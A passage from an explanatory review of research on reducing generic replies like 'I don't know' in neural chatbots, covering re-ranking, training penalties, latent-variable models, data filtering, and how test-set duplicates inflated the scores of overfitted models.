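For long replies, re-ranking added 0.28 to the score with ordinary candidates and 0.62 with diverse ones. The difference was smaller for short replies, probably because a beam of 10 already covers more of the reasonable short answers.

Random sampling also produces varied candidates. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They drew 16 replies to each message by top-k sampling and kept the reply from which a second network could best predict the message. Distinct-2 rose from 0.263 with greedy decoding to 0.456, while BLEU fell slightly, from 4.56 to 3.94. Sampling alone may account for part of the extra variety, since greedy decoding involves no randomness.

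Ordinary beam search did better than MMI on both measures, with a distinct-2 of 0.487 and a BLEU of 7.92. This is the reverse of the Twitter result, where beam search gave the least varied replies. The researchers had removed the blandest replies from the training data, which may explain the difference. Re-ranking may also help a stronger model less.

### Rewarding mutual information during training

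Ordinary beam search could find informative replies if the model itself learned to prefer them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had a likelihood-trained chatbot generate candidate replies. They scored each candidate on how well the message predicted the reply and how well the reply predicted the message, then adjusted the network to make high-scoring replies more probable. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output instead of copying examples.

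They then had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other for up to five turns, and rewarded each turn for three things:

- **Ease of answering (weight 0.25).** The reward is higher when an ordinary chatbot would be unlikely to answer the turn with any of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea".
- **New information (0.25).** The reward is lower when a speaker's turn is close in meaning to that speaker's previous one.
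- **Coherence (0.5).** The reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply given the conversation and of the previous turn given the reply, each divided by length.

The first reward penalises turns that are likely to get a dull answer, whether or not the turns themselves are dull. In practice, dull turns often get dull answers. In one simulated conversation, a chatbot that used MMI re-ranking said "I don't know what you are talking about", its partner answered "You don't know what you are saying", and they kept repeating these lines.

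| | Ordinary model | MMI re-ranking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns before a conversation stalled | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Different word pairs per word | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The first row is somewhat biased towards the new method. A conversation counted as stalled when a speaker used one of eight listed dull phrases or largely repeated itself, and the training had discouraged both. The human judgements are better evidence. Judges rated single replies about equally, preferring those from reinforcement learning 40% of the time and those from MMI re-ranking 36%. They found the reinforcement learning replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%, and preferred that method's whole simulated conversations by 72% to 12%.

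The new chatbot often achieved this by ending with a question. Asked its age, it said "I'm 16, why are you asking?", while MMI re-ranking gave only "I'm 16." It could still get stuck in longer loops, in which the two copies kept asking each other's name and age. The researchers conceded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation.

A reward based only on the probability of the message given the reply can fail completely. When Zhang and colleagues trained DialoGPT to maximise this probability, the model learned to repeat the message back, because a copy of a message predicts it best. Distinct-n would not detect this fault. The coherence reward also included the probability of the reply given the message, which should discourage copying because people rarely answer by repeating what they have just heard.

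### Adversarial Information Maximization

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) objected in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that MMI re-ranking only chooses among replies from a model that never learned to be informative. Their method, AIM, adds training signals from two other networks. One learns to tell human replies from generated ones, which pushes the chatbot towards the variety of human replies. The other predicts the original message from the generated reply.

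The second signal works because mutual information equals H(S) − H(S | T), the uncertainty about the message minus the uncertainty that remains once the reply is known. The recovering network's average loss can't be lower than H(S | T), so H(S) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. H(S) depends only on the messages, so training the chatbot to give replies from which the network can more easily recover the message raises this bound.

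The network that recovers the message from a reply can also become bland, guessing the same common message for many replies. A second version, DAIM, counters this by training the message-to-reply and reply-to-message networks together with the same kinds of signal. The researchers trained the methods on 2 million pairs and compared them on 2,000 Reddit messages.

| Method | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
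|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.85 | 0.040 | 0.153 |
| MMI re-ranking | 1.87 | 0.046 | 0.127 |
| Adversarial signal only | 1.83 | 0.052 | 0.199 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.050 | 0.205 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 0.054 | 0.220 |
| Human | – | 0.129 | 0.616 |

Most of the increase in variety came from the adversarial signal. Adding mutual information in AIM mainly raised the overlap with human replies. MMI re-ranking gave a lower distinct-2 than the ordinary model here, but a higher one on the researchers' Twitter data (0.105 against 0.084). Even DAIM's distinct-2 was little more than a third of that of human replies.

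Seven judges compared each pair of replies to 600 messages. They found DAIM more informative than MMI re-ranking 51.6% of the time, a statistically reliable but very small difference, and rated the two equally relevant. MMI re-ranking beat the ordinary model by only 51.0% to 49.0% on informativeness, and human replies beat DAIM by 61.5% to 38.5%. Training DAIM took about 3.5 times as much computation as training the ordinary model, which is a lot for so small a gain over re-ranking.

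### Later uses with larger models

Researchers still re-rank replies by how probable each one makes the message, now with large language models. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text in reverse order, so that it predicts questions from answers. They used it to choose among several answers from an ordinary model. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges the answers, this did up to 5% better than choosing the answer with the highest probability under the ordinary model.

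They also showed that favouring replies with a high forward probability has the same effect as lowering the temperature, whereas the reverse score can change the order in which replies are ranked, which no temperature can do. In the worked example, a temperature of 0.5 makes "I don't know" 25 times as probable as the specific reply. Multiplying each reply's probability by its reverse score, the probability of the message given that reply, makes the specific reply 20 times as probable as "I don't know".

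None of these scores rewards a model for giving different replies to the same message. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sought that kind of variety by using the mutual information between a strategy label and the model's solution. The researchers put a numbered label before each maths problem and rewarded the model both for correct answers and for solutions that depended on the label. Trying several labels then gives different attempts. The chance that at least one attempt was correct rose by about 3% on average for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but fell for a third with 1.5 billion.

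## What other changes to the loss, the model or the data were tried?

Researchers also tried to change training so that generic replies would no longer be the most probable. Some reduced the weight of common words in the loss or penalised replies that the chatbot overused. Others added a random variable to the model or removed generic replies from the training data. Most of these methods increased the number of different words and phrases in the replies. Human ratings improved less consistently, because making common words less probable does not make rarer ones relevant.

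### Giving common words and replies less weight

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, found that a trained chatbot opened 72% of its test replies with "i", which opens only 14% of the replies in the training data. They took this as a sign of over-confidence in frequent words. But greedy decoding would open every reply with "i" even if the word had a probability of only 14%, as long as no other word was more probable.

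Their explanation was that each occurrence of a word adds to the total loss, so common words dominate training. They therefore multiplied each word's loss by a weight, where f is the word's frequency:

w(word) = 1 − f(word) / f(most common word)

Their preferred version takes the frequencies from the chatbot's own replies. In one set of replies, the full stop made up 11% of tokens, "i" 10% and "'m" 5%, so their weights would be 0, 0.09 and 0.55. A rare word would have a weight close to 1.

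With these weights, the best possible model gives each word a probability proportional to its weight times the share of people who used it at that point, instead of the share alone. If 20% of people start their reply with "i" and 5% with "nothing", the ordinary loss makes "i" four times as probable as "nothing", while the weighted loss makes "nothing" nearly three times as probable as "i". With enough training on the weighted loss, the full stop would lose all its probability. Jiang and colleagues avoided this extreme by training with the ordinary loss first, then switching to the weighted loss and using distinct-1 to decide when to stop. Using the weighted loss from the start did not consistently improve the results.

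The table gives the number of different word pairs per 100 words.

| Method | OpenSubtitles | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 8.63 | 17.73 |
| Ordinary model, trained further in smaller batches | 14.16 | 17.54 |
| MMI, first form | 10.68 | 18.21 |
| MMI, second form | 12.19 | 15.16 |
| Confidence penalty | 15.59 | 18.15 |
| Frequency-aware loss | 20.47 | 24.18 |

The fairest baseline is the model trained further with the ordinary loss, because the frequency-aware model had the same amount of extra training. This further training accounts for almost half of the improvement on OpenSubtitles and none of it on Twitter. Using distinct-1 to decide when to stop training also favours models that score well on similar measures.

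The confidence penalty tests over-confidence more directly. It subtracts a small multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which rewards the model for spreading probability more widely. Compared with further ordinary training, it added only 1.4 word pairs per 100 words on OpenSubtitles and 0.6 on Twitter. A variant that adds one divided by the entropy to the loss reached 18.59 on OpenSubtitles and 18.67 on Twitter. Correcting over-confidence therefore helped, but less than reducing the weight of common words.

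Liu et al. put weights on whole replies instead. If n is the number of times a reply occurs in the training data, L is its length and L̄ is the average length of all replies, its score is

½ × exp(−0.33 × max(0, n − 3)) + ½ × exp(−0.33 × |L − L̄|)

Each reply's weight is its score divided by the highest score among replies to the same message. A reply that occurs once and has average length scores 1. If "I don't know" occurs thousands of times and is eight tokens shorter than average, it scores about 0.04, so it counts about 1/28 as much in training as a reply to the same message that scores 1.

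The models were trained on 7 million message-reply pairs from Chinese social media and generated replies to 100,000 new messages. The weights reduced the number of replies that were exactly "I don't know, either" from 3,296 to 847, whereas maximum mutual information (MMI) increased it to 4,404.

Three annotators also judged replies to 500 messages. They found 42% of the ordinary model's replies acceptable and 55% of the weighted model's. The share they rated both relevant and interesting rose from 10.6% to 18.1%. Most of the gain in acceptance came from weighting by length, which on its own raised it to 51%. Weighting by frequency alone left it at 42%. Only about 0.5% of the training replies occurred more than three times, so the frequency term had little to act on. The minimum-length rule for the Reddit chatbot also improved ratings without directly targeting generic replies.

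### Penalising what the chatbot overuses

Tianxing He and James Glass designed negative training to lower the probability of replies that a chatbot gives too often. The chatbot generates a reply to each training message, and the program calculates what share of the replies in recent batches match it exactly. If that share exceeds a threshold, one update makes the generated reply less probable and another makes the human reply more probable.

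On film subtitles, a threshold of 1% reduced the share of the most frequent reply from 20% to 3.1%, and a threshold of 0.1% reduced it to 0.6%, close to the human figure of 0.47%. Perplexity rose from 70.8 to 72.4 and 75.7 respectively. Some increase is expected because the model is no longer trained only to predict human replies. MMI reduced the share to 3.6% on the same data, but on Ubuntu technical support chats He and Glass could not find MMI settings that improved on the ordinary model.

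Early versions of He and Glass's retrained model produced long, ungrammatical replies. Every penalised reply contains an end marker, so the model had learned to avoid ending its sentences. They reduced the penalty on that marker to a tenth. They also noticed that the more varied replies could be irrelevant. When the speaker said "now these are long haired", the ordinary model replied "i don't know", and the retrained one replied "i've been in a very very good shape".

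Unlikelihood training penalises individual tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to the loss at each step:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers a list of unwanted tokens c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30. The list contains all the earlier tokens in the text except the correct next one, so the penalty mainly discourages repetition. In a second stage, the model writes its own continuations, and the loss penalises any token in a repeated sequence.

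They tested this on Wikipedia articles, with greedy decoding in all the model rows below.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Different words used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Penalty on earlier tokens | 28.3% | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Penalty on the model's own repetitions | 13.7% | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

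A model trained with the ordinary loss has almost the same perplexity as one trained with a penalty on its own repetitions, but it repeats itself three times as much. Welleck and colleagues concluded that the likelihood objective is not constrained enough. However, this result is mostly about variety within a text, and a chatbot that always says "I don't know" never repeats a four-word sequence within a reply.

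Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, adapted the method to words that a chatbot overuses across replies. The penalty on each generated word is proportional to

p(model) × log [p(model) / p(human)]

where the two probabilities are the word's shares of the chatbot's recent output and of human replies. If "i" makes up 10% of the chatbot's words and 5% of people's, this comes to 0.069. A word that the chatbot uses no more often than people do gets no penalty.

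In the ConvAI2 conversations, a group of very common words makes up 40% of what people say. The ordinary model used those words 49.1% of the time. The strongest penalty reduced this to 39.9%, but raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. The rarest words make up 10% of human text, and their share of the model's text rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%. The penalty therefore corrected the overuse of common words, but most of the probability it freed went to moderately common words.

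Niu and Bansal (2020), in *AVGOUT*, penalised common words without generating replies. They kept a running average of the probabilities the model gave to every word, and raised the loss when new predictions favoured words with a high average. The running average changes as the model does, so a word that becomes overused later in training is also penalised. But the model sometimes lowered this loss by producing misspelled words, which are rarer than the correct spellings and so score as more varied.

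### Comparing a reply with a worse one

The ranking penalty that Wu and colleagues derived from their analysis uses the message as well as word frequency. For each human reply y, training also draws a random reply y⁻ from the whole corpus. The loss is

−log p(y | x) + 0.1 × max(0, log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y | x) + 0.18)

The extra term is zero once the human reply's log-probability is at least 0.18 higher than the random reply's. If the human reply has a log-probability of −10 and the random reply, "I don't know", has −6, the penalty is 0.1 × (4 + 0.18), or about 0.42. Common replies are drawn at random most often, so the model is penalised for "I don't know" far more often than for any specific reply.

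The penalty also discourages a model from ignoring the message. A model that does so can't consistently rank the human reply above the random one, because without the message both are draws from the same distribution. The drawback is that the penalty applies to "I don't know" even when that reply would suit the message.

Annotators judged 1,000 replies from each model and found 36.4% informative with the ranking penalty, compared with 27.0% for the ordinary model and 28.2% for MMI. The share of unusable replies fell from 52.5% to 48.2%, so the gain in informative replies did not bring more irrelevant ones. Perplexity also fell, from 110.0 to 85.6, which is unusual for a method of this kind, but training took twice as long.

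Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, built a model that was dull on purpose. They objected that penalties based on frequency miss a generic reply if its exact wording is rare. They therefore selected the half of the training pairs whose replies followed the widest range of messages, and trained a "negative teacher" on those pairs alone. They then trained a second model, the student, on all the data, with a penalty for agreeing with the teacher:

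−Σ p(teacher) × log(1 − p(student))

The loss sums the unlikelihood penalty over all possible next words, weighting each word by the probability the dull teacher model gives it after this particular message. Further terms push the student's internal states away from the teacher's. Distinct-2 rose from 0.031 to 0.068 on DailyDialog, and by less on film subtitles, from 0.0071 to 0.0102.

### Latent variables

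A latent-variable model samples a list of random numbers, z, before it generates the first word, then produces the reply from both z and the message. For "What are you doing?", some values of z might lead to replies about going home and others to replies about cooking. A specific reply can be the most probable one for a given z, so even greedy decoding can give different replies to the same message when z changes. Serban and colleagues (2017) used this idea in a chatbot called VHRED, and Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) used it in a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE.

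The training data do not contain z, so a second network, q, has to infer it from the message and the human reply. Training maximises a lower bound on the reply's log-probability:

log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)] − D(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term is higher when z helps to predict the reply. The second is a penalty that grows with how much z adds to what the message already reveals about the reply.

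Models often learn not to use z, because using it doesn't lower the total loss if the part of the network that writes the reply can learn the full distribution by itself. On the toy corpus, a perfect model without z has a loss of 3.75 nats. If z identified the reply completely, the prediction loss would drop to zero, but the penalty for conveying that much information would be at least 3.75 nats, so the total would be no lower. Early in training, z is mostly noise, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make z independent of the reply, which removes the penalty. The model then behaves like an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model. Researchers try to prevent this by introducing the penalty gradually, or by hiding some of the reply's earlier words so that the network has to rely on z.

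Later comparisons differ on how much these models help. Wu and colleagues' annotators rated 30.0% of the CVAE's replies informative, three percentage points more than the ordinary model's. In Niu and Bansal's study, judges gave VHRED's replies 3.12 for richness of content and an ordinary model's 2.62, and rated the two about equally plausible. In the negative distillation experiments, however, the CVAE had a lower distinct-2 than the ordinary model on DailyDialog (0.020 against 0.031), and its replies overlapped much less with human replies.

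Niu and Bansal got better results by letting the designer set the extra input. During training, each message came with a label scaled by how uncommon the words in its human reply were. At test time, they set the label for a more or less unusual reply. This model had the highest ratings of the seven they compared, with 3.83 for plausibility and 3.47 for richness. Unlike a penalty, the label does not push the model away from the human replies it is learning from. The model's distinct-2 was 0.0301, almost the same as the ordinary model's 0.0298, so the improvement would not have been visible from that measure alone.

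### Adversarial training

Part of AIM's training signal came from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell human replies from generated ones. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) had already used one to train chatbots in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. One refinement was to reward each step of a reply separately.

The basic version did not solve the problem of generic replies when He and Glass tried it. The most frequent reply's share of responses fell only from 20% to 18.8% on film subtitles, and it rose from 37.4% to 49% on telephone calls. They suggested that the method still makes the chatbot's own samples more probable, by varying amounts, and so never lowers the probability of a bad reply strongly enough.

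The toy corpus suggests another reason. The discriminator receives random samples from the chatbot. If the chatbot has learned the human frequencies, "I don't know" makes up 10% of both those samples and the human replies, so the discriminator can't use that reply to tell them apart, even though greedy decoding would still produce it every time.

Comparisons of adversarial and likelihood training also depend on the temperature. Since temperature trades quality against variety, a model can look better at one setting only because it strikes a different balance between the two. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of each model and compared quality at equal levels of variety. Models trained by likelihood offered a better trade-off than adversarial ones on every measure they studied. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later reported an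 adversarial model that did slightly better than likelihood training on one measure, though the likelihood model's samples appeared more varied on another. Neither paper tested replies to messages, but their results give little reason to expect that adversarial training alone would beat likelihood training with a well-chosen temperature.

### Removing generic replies from the data

Csaky and colleagues left the model and the loss alone and deleted training pairs. To find generic replies, they calculated the entropy of the messages that each reply follows:

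H(reply) = −Σ p(message | reply) × log₂ p(message | reply)

A reply that occurs once has an entropy of zero, while one that follows four different messages, once each, has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy was also calculated for each message over its replies, to find open-ended messages, which receive many different replies.

On DailyDialog, they filtered out utterances with an entropy above 1 bit. Filtering by reply removed 7.0% of the pairs, filtering by message removed 5.6%, and doing both removed 12.2%. The table gives the results for the transformer at its lowest validation loss.

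| Pairs removed | Words per reply | Word entropy | distinct-2 | KL divergence | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 7.30 | 0.149 | 0.330 | 0.119 |
| Those with generic replies | 10.9 | 7.67 | 0.150 | 0.286 | 0.146 |
| Those with open-ended messages | 9.4 | 7.19 | 0.130 | 0.462 | 0.117 |
| Both kinds | 9.8 | 7.44 | 0.138 | 0.315 | 0.136 |

Removing generic replies worked best. Distinct-2 hardly changed, but the replies were longer, so the chatbot used roughly 30% more different word pairs in total. Removing open-ended messages made most scores worse, perhaps because it also removed specific replies. In the corpus of 100 messages, "I don't know" follows every message and has an entropy of 6.6 bits, while each specific reply follows one message and has an entropy of zero, so filtering by reply removes exactly the generic pairs. But every message has an entropy of 5.4 bits, so filtering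 by message would delete the specific replies along with the generic ones.

Csaky and colleagues also tried grouping similar sentences before calculating the entropy, so that small differences in wording would not hide a generic reply. This worked less well than exact matching, probably because the groups included unrelated sentences.

The benefit was less clear on other data. On film dialogue, removing both kinds of pair raised distinct-2 from 0.001 to 0.008, still far below the human score of 0.31. On Twitter, filtering lowered distinct-2. No human judges rated the replies, so it is unknown whether the longer replies on DailyDialog were also better.

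### Which gains did people notice?

The table shows how often judges preferred each method's replies to those of the ordinary model. The remaining judgements were ties.

| Method and conversations | What judges compared | New method | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-aware loss, Twitter | Relevance, interest and grammar | 38.6% | 21.5% |
| Negative training, telephone calls | Overall preference | 36.4% | 18.3% |
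| Negative training, Ubuntu | Overall preference | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| Negative training, film subtitles | Overall preference | 22.6% | 19.0% |
| Negative distillation, DailyDialog | Informativeness | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| Negative distillation, DailyDialog | Relevance | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| Negative distillation, DailyDialog | Fluency | 14.7% | 9.3% |

All the differences favour the new methods, but some are better supported than others. For negative training on film subtitles, the percentages amount to about 68 replies against 57, a difference that could easily be chance. Negative training also reduced the frequency of the most common reply most sharply on this dataset, but judges saw one reply at a time, so they could not notice that the ordinary chatbot kept repeating itself. The negative distillation result is striking but is based on only 50 messages.

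The replies to the same 50 messages also showed that the earlier penalties reduced fluency. Judges found negative distillation more fluent than negative training in 91.3% of comparisons and less fluent in 0.7%. Against unlikelihood training, the figures were 92.7% and zero. Both older methods answered "The phone turns off by itself" with "I see" followed by disconnected fragments, much like the early replies that He and Glass had traced to the end marker. However, Li, Feng and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, and for unlikelihood they chose the strongest penalty that Li, Roller and colleagues had tested. Negative distillation answered the same message with "I am calling to tell you that he is in the right desk". The ordinary model's reply, "What's the problem?", is generic, but it is the only one of the four that makes sense.

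Unlikelihood training did better with pretrained models. Li, Roller and colleagues started from a transformer trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples, and judges significantly preferred the version with the penalty on overused words as a partner for a long conversation. On Wikipedia text, with beam search for each model, crowd workers chose the one trained with both of Welleck and colleagues' penalties over the ordinary one 82% of the time. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling instead, crowd workers chose the penalised model 59% of the time, which could be chance, and language researchers chose it 83% of the time.

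The penalty on repeated sequences also worked on GPT-2, where it reduced repeated four-word sequences from 50.6% to 4.2% with little change in perplexity, but this measures only repetition within a text. The frequency-aware loss, negative training, the ranking penalty and negative distillation were all tested on networks trained from scratch on dialogue, so those tests don't show how much a large pretrained model would gain.

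UpSkill (2026) is a newer objective for large models, designed instead to increase variety across samples. Its tests used maths problems, so they do not show whether it would make conversational replies less generic.

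## What happened when chatbots were trained past the lowest validation loss?

Richárd Csáky reported that a chatbot's replies can become less generic if training continues after the validation loss starts to rise, the point at which researchers normally stop. He did not change the loss function, the model or the data. He based this finding on replies he selected himself. A larger study he wrote with two colleagues found a similar improvement in automatic scores, but those scores are inflated because many of the test conversations were also in the training data.

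### Film chatbots at 20,000 and 219,000 steps

Csáky wrote his study around 2017 and posted it in 2019. He trained a transformer on about 200,000 exchanges from the Cornell film corpus and held out another 20,000. A second version also received the names of the speaker and the addressee. Both models soon began to overfit, so he calculated perplexity and BLEU before the validation loss rose, at 20,000 training steps for the first model and 16,000 for the second.

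The sample replies he published come from much later, at 219,000 and 238,000 steps. He reported that the models usually gave very generic replies before overfitting, and that letting them overfit "a little" made their replies more varied and interesting. By a rough estimate, 219,000 steps is 300 passes through the training data, so the overfitting was more than slight.

The table shows some of the replies. For comparison, the second column shows replies from a model that did not overfit, which Csáky trained on 62 million sentences of film subtitles.

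| Message | Subtitle model | Cornell model, 219,000 steps | Cornell model with names, 238,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| where are you from? | where are you? | south america | new york |
| what is your job? | i don't know | my job my rules | i need a vacation |
| how many legs does a spider have? | i don't know | two | thirty |
| what is the color of blood? | i don't know | it is the rabbit | beautiful |
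| is sky blue or black? | yes | blue eyes | a car accident |
| what is the purpose of life? | i don't know | i don't know | my father |

The overfitted models are less repetitive. Csáky lists replies to 35 messages, and the subtitle model answered "I don't know" to at least 18 of them. The Cornell model did so six times, and five of those were replies to questions about the purpose of life, death or emotions, which are hard to answer specifically.

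Many of the new replies do not fit the message. "A car accident" is an unusual answer to a question about the sky, but it is no more useful than "I don't know". Other replies look memorised. When asked its name, the Cornell model generated "my name is sir robin of camelot!", which probably comes from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, where a bridge keeper asks the knights that question.

Another model still gave some generic replies despite overfitting. Csáky trained the subtitle model further on the Cornell corpus, where its validation loss began to rise immediately. After 370,000 more steps, it still answered six of the seven philosophical questions with a garbled version of "I don't know", in which a marker for an unknown word replaced the "not". Even so, Csáky thought its replies were better than the original subtitle model's.

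### What the samples can establish

Csáky did not publish the Cornell models' replies from before overfitting, so readers cannot compare the same model's replies at two points in training. They have only his description of the earlier replies and a comparison with the subtitle model, which was trained on different data. The subtitle model's loss had stopped improving early, which he thought might be due to poor settings or too small a network.

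Csáky also chose which messages and which points in training to show. The messages were a subset of those Vinyals and Le had used to demonstrate their chatbot, and many are short, common questions that film characters ask each other. He picked the later versions because he liked their replies. No one rated the replies without knowing which model had produced them. Csáky acknowledged that a proper comparison would need random messages and human judges, and that none of his models matched Vinyals and Le's chatbot.

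The perplexities in the study add little because they come from different datasets. The Cornell model had a perplexity of 17, the same as Vinyals and Le's chatbot, but one figure is for film scripts and the other for subtitles. Csáky noted that the subtitle model had a much lower perplexity than the version trained further on Cornell (11.7 against 24.6), although its replies were worse. He took this as evidence that the loss is a poor guide to quality. But he measured each model on held-out text from its own dataset, so the gap may mean only that the Cornell text was harder to predict. The relevant comparison is between earlier and later stages of training one model, where validation loss rose and, in his judgement, the replies improved.

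### The same test with automatic scores

In the 2019 paper that introduced entropy-based filtering, Csaky and colleagues trained a transformer on DailyDialog for 300,000 steps, or about 640 epochs (passes through the training data). Validation loss was lowest after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. Most of their 17 automatic measures kept improving until about 100,000 steps and then levelled off. The measures of similarity to the human reply never got worse.

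The next table compares the model trained on unfiltered data at its lowest validation loss with the same model after 150 epochs (about 70,000 steps). It also shows scores for replies drawn at random from the training data and for human replies.

| Measure | Lowest validation loss | After 150 epochs | Random replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 8.6 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 14.1 |
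| distinct-2 | 0.149 | 0.297 | 0.379 | 0.362 |
| KL divergence | 0.330 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.530 | 0.602 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.142 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 1 |

Distinct-2 doubled, even though longer replies tend to lower it. Judging from reply length and distinct-1, the number of different words the model used also more than doubled, to about 5,000. Training for 150 epochs on the unfiltered data raised BLEU-4 by 0.196, far more than the 0.027 gained at the lowest loss by filtering generic replies out of the data.

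The model used greedy decoding, so the added variety is across messages.

Higher variety alone would prove little, since random replies score even higher on distinct-2. The KL divergence after 150 epochs is also close to that of random replies, as we would expect if the model were reproducing lines from its training data. BLEU-1 looks like better evidence, because random replies score only 0.090, while the overfitted model's replies shared many more words with people's actual replies to the same messages.

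That is surprising, because even an excellent chatbot should seldom use the same words as one particular person. Csaky and colleagues suggested that the result might be due to "many identical inputs in train and test splits", meaning that the same messages occurred in both the training and test data.

### Test conversations in the training data

Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, measured how common such duplicates are. They treated each utterance as a collection of words, ignoring order, and calculated the overlap between two utterances as

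overlap = 2 × (number of shared words) / (total number of words in both)

To compare two exchanges, they calculated the overlap between the messages and the overlap between the replies, and kept the lower value. This way, two exchanges do not count as duplicates just because both begin with "hello". For each test exchange, they then looked for the training exchange with the highest overlap.

In DailyDialog, 23.15% of test exchanges had an exact copy in the training data. In the tested version of OpenSubtitles, 34.49% did. Many other test exchanges were nearly identical to training exchanges, differing only in details such as a speaker label. DailyDialog's source websites probably share teaching materials, and OpenSubtitles can contain several versions of the same film under different identifiers.

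Wen and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a small pretrained network, and scored it on the original test set and on a version without the duplicates. On DailyDialog, its BLEU-2 score fell from about 34 out of 100 to about 8 without the duplicates. On OpenSubtitles, it fell from 15 to 3. The model and its replies to the remaining messages stayed the same, so the duplicates alone account for the difference.

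The duplicates also changed the apparent effect of longer training. With them in the test set, BLEU-2 took more epochs to level off, and on OpenSubtitles it was still rising after 1,000 epochs because the model was still memorising. Some of its replies contained facts it could not have worked out from the message. Given only "Nice to see you, Patrick", it answered "Bob! I hear your team won the match." The same exchange was in the training data.

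### How much of the gain is copying?

A simple calculation shows that copying could account for the whole BLEU increase in the 2019 study. Suppose that after 150 epochs the model reproduced the human reply exactly for 23.15% of test messages, scoring 1 on each, and did no better than before on the rest. Its BLEU-1 score would be

0.2315 × 1 + 0.7685 × 0.142 = 0.341

The actual score was 0.333. The same calculation works for the other measures that compare the chatbot's reply with the human one. The last three measures in the table compare the two replies' meanings using word vectors.

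| Measure | Lowest validation loss | Predicted from copying alone | Actual, after 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.142 | 0.341 | 0.333 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.135 | 0.335 | 0.333 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.130 | 0.331 | 0.328 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.119 | 0.323 | 0.315 |
| Embedding average | 0.540 | 0.646 | 0.655 |
| Embedding extrema | 0.497 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Embedding greedy | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.640 |

Every prediction is within 0.02 of the actual score, though such a close match is partly luck. The two studies divided DailyDialog differently, so the share of duplicates may have differed. Near-duplicates would raise the scores further, while messages with several recorded replies would make exact copying harder. Still, the calculation gives little reason to think that overfitting made replies to unfamiliar messages any more like human ones.

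Copying probably explains only part of the increase in reply length. If 23.15% of the replies were copies averaging 14.1 words, the human average, and the rest stayed at 8.6, the overall average would be 9.9 words. It was 11.5, so the other replies probably grew too, to about 10.7 words. This estimate assumes that the copied replies were of typical length. If they were, extra training did change how the model answered new messages, although longer replies are not necessarily better.

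Distinct-2 cannot be divided up in this way because it depends on how often word pairs recur across the whole set of replies. Copied human replies would raise it. Wen and colleagues argue that duplicates inflated both BLEU and distinct-n for two published chatbots, which did not clearly beat standard models on cleaned data. But they did not measure distinct-n for the same model with and without duplicates, so the size of the effect on variety is unknown.

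Researchers had noticed the problem before 2022. *Adversarial Learning on the Latent Space for Diverse Dialog Generation* (Khan, Sahu and colleagues, 2019) used a version of DailyDialog without duplicates and marked the scores it took from an earlier paper as based on data with duplicates. For *The Gutenberg Dialogue Dataset* (2020), Csáky and his 2019 co-author Gábor Recski removed exchanges from the DailyDialog training data that overlapped with the test set. They wrote that the earlier "inflated results" were partly due to this overlap.

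Without the duplicates, their transformer had a distinct-2 of 0.063 and a KL divergence of 0.88 at its lowest validation loss, compared with 0.149 and 0.330 in the earlier study. They had also reduced dropout and prepared the test data differently, so the duplicates may not explain all of the change. But the results suggest that copying had already improved the earlier model's scores by the point where training would normally stop.

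This is plausible, because the validation set probably also contained duplicates of training exchanges. Memorising those exchanges would lower the validation loss, which would delay its lowest point and make the later rise smaller than it would be on new conversations.

The obvious next experiment was to train the model on the cleaned data for 150 epochs, but Csáky and Recski reported DailyDialog results only at the lowest validation loss. They expected further training to raise BLEU scores on their other datasets, but the evidence they cited was the 2019 study.

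### Replies to messages outside the training data

The duplicates have less effect on a set of examples in the 2019 paper, because Csaky and colleagues randomly selected the test messages and checked that they were not in the training data. The appendix contains 32 pairs of replies, from before and after overfitting, by the model trained on unfiltered data.

| Message | Reply at lowest validation loss | Reply after overfitting |
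|---|---|---|
| yes. the reservation under mr. watson. | ok. | could you spell that please? |
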